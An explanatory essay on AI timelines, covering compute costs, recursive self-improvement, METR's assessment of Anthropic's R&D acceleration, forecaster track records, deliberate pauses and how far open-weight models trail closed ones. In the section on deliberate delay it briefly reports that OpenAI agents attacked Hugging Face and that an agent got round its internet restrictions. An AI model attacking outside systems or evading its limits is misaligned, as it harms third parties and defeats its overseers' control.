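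Money may set the limit after that. At a rough industry estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, a 2-gigawatt site costs $100 billion, which the largest technology companies can finance. A site ten times as large would cost about $1 trillion and use more electricity than New York State does on average. Unless AI companies earn something like a trillion dollars a year, pretraining computation will probably grow much more slowly after about 2030. Better chips would still add to it, but another large increase might take until the mid-2030s.

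## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Slower growth in computing power would matter less if AI found better ways to use the chips that companies already have. If AI makes progress faster than it was in the past, forecasts that extend past trends will give too late a date for AGI.

Suppose AGI is ten years away at the 2024 rate of progress. If the rate doubles and stays there, the wait falls to five years. If it doubles and then rises by 50% each year, the first three years bring 2, 3 and 4.5 years' worth of progress, and AGI is just over three years away. If it doubles for one year and then falls back, the wait is nine years. Trends measured since 2024 already include part of any recent speed-up, so a forecaster who starts from one of them and then adds a speed-up could count that part twice.

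### Good's argument and the condition it needs

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

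This process, now called recursive self-improvement, could begin well before a machine surpasses every human. A model that is merely useful to programmers can help a company write training code and run experiments. The company then builds its next model sooner, and that model helps even more with the one after it.

Good was too confident, because a loop like this can also die out. Ideas tend to get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Limited computing power is another obstacle, since researchers test many of their ideas by training models, and a thousand AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. The loop sustains itself only if, despite these obstacles, each gain leads to a further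 gain at least as large.

Suppose human researchers raise a model's score on some index by 10 points, and AI then adds to this gain in rounds of equal length. Let k be the number of further points that each point gained brings.

| | Loop that fades (k = 0.5) | Loop that grows (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First gain | 10 | 10 |
| Second gain | 5 | 12 |
| Third gain | 2.5 | 14.4 |
| Fourth gain | 1.25 | 17.3 |
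| Total after ten rounds | just under 20 | about 260 |

When k is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − k), which is 20 when k is 0.5. When k is above 1, the total grows without limit until k falls below 1. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

A loop that fades can still speed up progress substantially. If k is 0.5, AI doubles the progress that people and new chips would produce alone, but a company moving at that pace could still be far from an explosion.

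### What companies report about code

The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. The speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public.

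Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original work on time horizons, argues that the eightfold rise still implies a large gain. He calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that a researcher's output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree.

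The assumption about quality is doubtful. Among the GitHub developers Demirer and colleagues studied, lines of code rose far more than releases. Anthropic's engineers may waste less code, but a line count can't show that.

Staff estimates are even harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate such effects. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced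 programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold productivity gain to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. According to the post, a gain of that size is very unlikely. A 12-fold gain in this sense would be even harder to believe, though an employee may well do some tasks 12 times as fast.

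### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published a much more thorough assessment on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. The team also examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

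METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rise was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's chart shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

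Bot Mutiny reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5, which did not have all this data, had put the acceleration at 1.7. The newer models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. With public models alone, a sceptic could still argue this, as the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (thezvi) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's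 Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the data fitted quite well, but only with a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. METR was confident that Anthropic's training computation had not started growing faster. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, mostly by assisting people and only occasionally by working alone. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

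Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

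His reason is plausible, since any method that made Anthropic faster would probably help its rivals too. Even so, readers can examine the chart behind only one of the two main figures, the 1.9, and have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR itself says the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

### What Anthropic told the public and investors

Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI was speeding up research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement, according to Benzinga (2026). In September, its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

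In the private version of the August report, Anthropic was less sure that the figure was below two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate was just under two; Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public version could hardly have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

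The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed too. In an amended investor filing, Anthropic said that it might reach such an acceleration very soon but had not yet judged that any model had done so. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had used AI to develop models and had failed to recognise jumps in their capabilities until development was complete.

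Anthropic was about to list its shares during these months, which gave it mixed incentives. Fast progress attracts investors, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. But companies also list risks in such filings so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes a warning that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. The wish to attract investors can't easily explain, on its own, why the public August report sounded more cautious than the private one.

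### Other explanations for the faster pace

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, offers the best rival explanation. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic may simply have got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

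This fits METR's finding that total training computation did not grow faster, since a company can get more from the same computation by using it differently. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI accounts for most of the acceleration today, but most of the evidence for that view is hidden.

If the main cause is a new training method, the line should get steeper once and then stay roughly straight, which is how nostalgebraist describes both companies' records so far. If the main cause is AI assistance, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve. A year of data with three recent unreleased models is too little to tell which explanation is right. Public records of discoveries could provide a check that doesn't depend on company data, and Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush at METR have begun looking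 for an acceleration in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His main reasons are that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

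The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes "lossy" self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI but part of the gain is lost along the way. An agent that proposes a hundred experiments is little help if the company has chips for only ten, or if nobody has time to interpret the results. Code review became such a bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied.

METR's figures can be roughly compared with Naam's. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI contributes 0.8 of the current rate of 2. In the simple loop described earlier, k equals AI's share of total progress, so k is 0.8/2, or 0.4. METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives a k of about 0.2, and its upper figure of 3 gives about 0.5. If Naam measures strength in the same way, his estimate corresponds to a k between 0.1 and 0.2.

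By this calculation, Naam may underestimate the loop at Anthropic, but he is right that it was not yet sustaining itself. The calculation is crude because it assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025 and leaves out whatever the newest models have yet to contribute. The newest of the three unreleased models finished training only in September or October, so it had little time to speed anything up.

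People who expect a faster loop reply that k will change. By Amdahl's law, research can go at most ten times as fast while people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed. That limit disappears when AI takes over the last tenth. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next year, though it was not confident. It also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projects from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

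Sceptics have also underestimated the pace recently. Ryan Greenblatt, who expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, was among those surprised by METR's report. In an essay published in September, before the report, Naam argued that there was no sign of acceleration. That claim is now difficult to maintain for Anthropic, although it may still be true of other companies. Naam also wrote that he could be wrong and that the debate needed better data.

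However, Todd's extrapolation depends on more than the present trend continuing. To lead research, an AI must also choose which questions are worth asking, but METR's assessment covers well-specified tasks. In METR's tests, models failed to design any evaluation that its staff found useful. AI could therefore speed up the measurable part of research while human judgement continues to limit the rest.

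While k is below 1, AI multiplies the progress that comes from people and computing power but can't replace it. If growth in computing slows after 2030, AI progress would slow in roughly the same proportion. Before then, even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could bring AGI several years closer. With k at 0.4, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which shortens a ten-year wait to six years.

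## What forecasters expect and how their dates have moved

How much a faster pace matters depends on how far away AGI was to begin with. In late 2026, the main published forecasts ranged from 2027 to 2098. Much of this range exists because the forecasts answer different questions.

### What the forecasts ask

Metaculus is a website that lets anyone enter a forecast and combines the entries into one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel of AI experts and on "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish in leading AI venues. The latest forecast from Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

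| Forecast | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four set tests | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour interrogation | July 2026 | October 2032 |
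| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Machines can take over every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

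The single dates are medians, by which the typical forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The institute's 2050 is an exception because it assumes AGI will arrive this century. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% only after 2050.

AI Impacts has the largest sample. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws on. The answers predate GPT-5 and were more than 18 months old when they came out in September 2026.

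A newer but much smaller poll had a very different result. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. About two-thirds therefore thought AGI existed or would within five years, yet 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of the sample held both views. With so few respondents, the poll is weak evidence about the field. Its definition is also far easier to meet than "every task", which probably explains part of the gap.

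### One line of systems, three dates

An early wording of the weaker Metaculus question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
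- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

A model trained on much of the web would have trouble meeting the limit on SAT exams, however good it is at mathematics. If a developer leaves the exams out of its training data and in 2028 builds a system that passes all four tests, weakly general AI will have arrived.

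Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets out the second question's requirement, a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send images and sound as well as text. In a hypothetical test, one judge sends a recording of a child practising the piano and asks which bar keeps going wrong. An hour later she asks whether the child would manage a second piece, and the system gives itself away because it has lost track of its first answer. In this example, a successor with a better memory passes in 2032.

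By then the system does most office work, but it isn't high-level machine intelligence as AI Impacts defines it. A robot running its successor can fit a boiler, but it costs more than a plumber. Suppose the price falls far enough to meet the definition in 2045. The three dates then span 17 years, even though nobody disagreed about how fast the technology improved.

The difference between the two AI Impacts dates is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the previous round, notes that AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that full automation also requires economic deployment. But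 according to Portfolio, the question was when every occupation *could* be automated, and the researchers do not know why the gap is so large. If similar questions can produce medians 56 years apart, how the answers to one question change over time is more informative than any single date.

### The surveys before and after GPT-4

| AI Impacts survey | High-level machine intelligence | All occupations |
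|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first date moved by two years between 2016 and 2022, then by 12 years in the fourteen months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The sample also grew from about 700 researchers at two venues to 2,778 at six, so some of the shift may reflect a change in who answered. But the date for all occupations moved in the same direction, by 48 years, and both dates kept moving in 2024, when the sample again came from six venues.

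Metaculus forecasts have instead moved later. The median date for weakly general AI was once 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the betting site Manifold. In July 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2 May 2027, and a year later it was August 2028. The median on the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was April 2030 as of February 2025 and October 2032 as of July 2026.

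These dates could have moved later because time passed, without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. In July 2025 they gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, they had given it about a 36% chance of arriving by late July 2026, and it had not arrived. Had nothing else changed, the new median would split the remaining 64% in half and fall at the old 68th percentile, or about June 2029. The actual median was ten months earlier, so forecasters had shifted towards earlier dates, but not by enough to offset the time that had passed.

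### *AI 2027* and its authors' changes of mind

Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland himself did not expect superhuman coders until 2030. In the supporting *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed that neither governments nor the companies would slow development.

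The team has since moved its dates both earlier and later. Its "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
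|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Early 2032 | AI would speed up research less before it fully automates coding |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | METR's time horizons were growing faster |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Also probably 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. News coverage focused on superintelligence, which the new forecast placed in 2034. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). He also pointed to the "enormous inertia" of the real world.

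Three months later, the team had changed its mind in response to new models. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a measurement. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4).

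In August the team extrapolated the arrival date of an automated coder separately from time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The results were very similar, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. Within three months METR's assessment had overturned the forecast, so the three methods had evidently shared an error that their agreement did not reveal. Lifland and colleagues calculate from the assessment that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

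The November forecast also combines several extrapolations. Extending recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The team's full model gives February 2027 if it has to match only the November figure of 1.7, and a later date if it also has to match an estimate of 1.2 for May. Most of these calculations draw on the same recent burst of progress at Anthropic, so they should count for less than independent forecasts would.

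### How accurate the forecasters have been

Predictions of AGI by 2025 failed. Weakly general AI did not arrive by October 2025, once the Metaculus median, and the question was still open in July 2026. One Manifold user had bet against it because of the requirement to play *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that one system must pass every test. Requirements like these can keep a question open long after AI has become useful.

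On narrower questions, forecasters have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The writer Benjamin Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, scored his own and others' predictions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
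| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most: about three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

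Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The miss was large in mathematics, where the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated it.

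Todd has a stake in the result of his comparison, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Many of the questions also concern tests of the kind developers were improving on fastest. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so people who underestimate progress on benchmarks may still be right about the wider economy. The record is a good reason to bring forward a date for superhuman mathematics, but a weaker reason to do the same for a milestone that covers every non-physical occupation.

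General disbelief in AI also doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' errors. When the institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, their median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters and experts were only three years apart on AGI, at 2047 and 2050. The experts therefore expected AGI 20 years after models could do those software tasks. Their 2050 date depends heavily on that interval, which no benchmark result has yet tested.

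*AI 2027* has held up better than expected by many of its critics, including Marcus, who had called it a work of fiction. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in April. In September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion. The scenario was wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects into one, and about the leading American companies, which were less secure than it supposed. The team graded its own work and could choose which measures to include, so its 70–90% estimate is less reliable than the revenue figure. By November the team believed that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, although this belief depends on METR's estimate.

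### Deliberate delay

Forecasts can also be wrong because people decide to slow development down. The members of the AI Futures Project had not agreed whether to allow for this, and in August they decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Metaculus asks when a system will be "publicly announced", so its forecasters have to allow for pauses, regulation and companies that keep a model to themselves. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two sets of dates.

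Developers paused some training in 2026, but pauses like these hardly change a forecast measured in years. In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning on its latest models, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September it stopped training its most capable models with tools because an agent had got round its internet restrictions, and it reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. GPT-6.2 Astra still came out on 17 November. If time horizons double every four months, even a complete two-week stop would delay progress by only about a ninth of a doubling.

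The limits that Pachocki proposed in November could change a forecast a great deal. Asianet Newsable reports that developers would commit not to cross certain levels of perplexity and other measures until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Altman supported the idea. The research needed to reach that milestone might take one year or ten. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a limit that holds until after that date. The overall chance falls to 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, with no change in what the technology can do.

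The effect would depend on the limit's terms. Training a model to reason does not lower its perplexity, so developers could keep improving their models that way under a limit on perplexity alone. Every serious competitor would also have to sign. Alexandr Wang of Meta called for urgent progress on safety that same month, but supporting safety in general is a much smaller commitment than accepting a specific limit.

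### The one-year timelines of November 2026

After METR's assessment, several well-known figures began to talk about timelines of months. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Cotra of METR said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects these statements and stresses that they remain outliers. Most people who fear such outcomes expect them in a few years, not a few months.

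The shift includes people who were not already alarmed. According to thezvi, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he had thought that difficulty learning on the job would hold AI back for years.

Critics object mainly to the evidence. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Others doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. thezvi finds the sudden change of mind odd because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. If METR largely confirmed their accounts, people who believed the companies had little reason to move their dates by a year or more in November.

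The one-year view also requires more than the doubling METR reported, because the feedback loop would have to become self-sustaining within months. Without a slowdown, thezvi would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 will be easier to check than most, unless the companies adopt the industry-wide pause they recommend, in which case nobody could tell whether the date had been right.

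## How closely open models follow the leading closed ones

If the leading companies slowed down, the delay would last only until someone else caught up. Some of the developers closest behind them make open-weight models. In late 2026 the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by two to ten months, depending on the measure.

### Cheap imitations of ChatGPT

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone leaked the files through the forum 4chan, making them available to anyone. LLaMA was pretrained but not instruction-tuned.

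Academics added the missing step cheaply. A Stanford team paid less than $500 to have one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models write 52,000 example instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them for less than $100 to make Alpaca. Vicuna followed at the end of March. Its developers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, spent about $300 training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They had GPT-4 grade the answers and announced that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though they admitted the test was unscientific.

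In May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", meaning that neither company had a lasting advantage over competitors. He wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He expected few people to pay for a closed model if a free one was about as good.

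### What imitation copied

Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested this optimism the same month in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Standard tests gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after it, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. The model had learned to copy ChatGPT's confident tone and well-organised lists, and the crowd workers often missed its factual mistakes. More imitation data did not close the gap, but starting from a larger pretrained model helped.

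Imitation did work for a narrow task. When the researchers trained the same LLaMA model only on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose to 27. They concluded that open developers would gain most by building better pretrained models.

This undercuts the memo's comparison of costs, because the $100 covered only the last and cheapest step of training. Meta had used 2,048 processors for about three weeks to pretrain the largest LLaMA.

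### Matching GPT-4 and then o1

Meta also built the first open-weight model that clearly matched GPT-4. It released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4, as TIME reported. On Epoch AI's index, Llama scored 129.1 and the original GPT-4 scored 126.0. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had come within 0.3 points of GPT-4 that June, well inside the margin of error, so an open model arguably matched GPT-4 slightly earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took almost twice as much computation as training GPT-4.

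DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, was a bigger surprise. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, only four months earlier, but had hidden the model's reasoning steps and revealed little about its training. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, along with a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1 scored 139.9 on Epoch AI's index, between the o1 preview (136.0) and the full o1 (142.8). Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took a sixth as much computation as training GPT-4.

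Other developers could now copy the method and train their own models on R1's reasoning, which the model displayed in full. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day as investors wondered whether good models still required so many chips.

R1's practical effect was smaller at first. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models of mid-2026 that they consider capable of much of the coding work behind Anthropic's revenue.

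### Counting the days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag by counting back from the day an open-weight model's files became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. He uses scores from the Progress Index, published by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, because it puts models from different years on one scale.

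On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so it took 64 days to catch up with Fable 5.1. No open-weight model beat Kimi's score in the remaining 29 days.

Neither figure shows how long open developers will take to match the newest closed models. By 3 December, no open-weight model had reached Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

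The measured lag can depend heavily on which closed model it is counted from. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o, but Llama came out 16 months after GPT-4. Closed models had gained only about three points on Epoch AI's index between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so Llama passed GPT-4 and caught up with the much newer GPT-4o at the same time.

Predicting the lag by extending its past trend is risky. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the downward trend in the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index. The extended line reached zero on 3 December 2026, the day on which Raschka found a gap of 93 days. Dborin himself did not believe this projection. Across 18 tests and indexes, the average lag had stayed just under five months. It had shrunk from 15 months to one or two in coding, but had grown somewhat in most other areas.

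### Why other measures show a wider gap

Researchers have repeatedly measured the lag in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cybersecurity abilities since 2023 and found closed models ahead throughout. Lyptus Research has estimated the lag from the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another estimate for cybersecurity and one for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

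| Measure (2026) | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, November | 64 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September | about 7 months |

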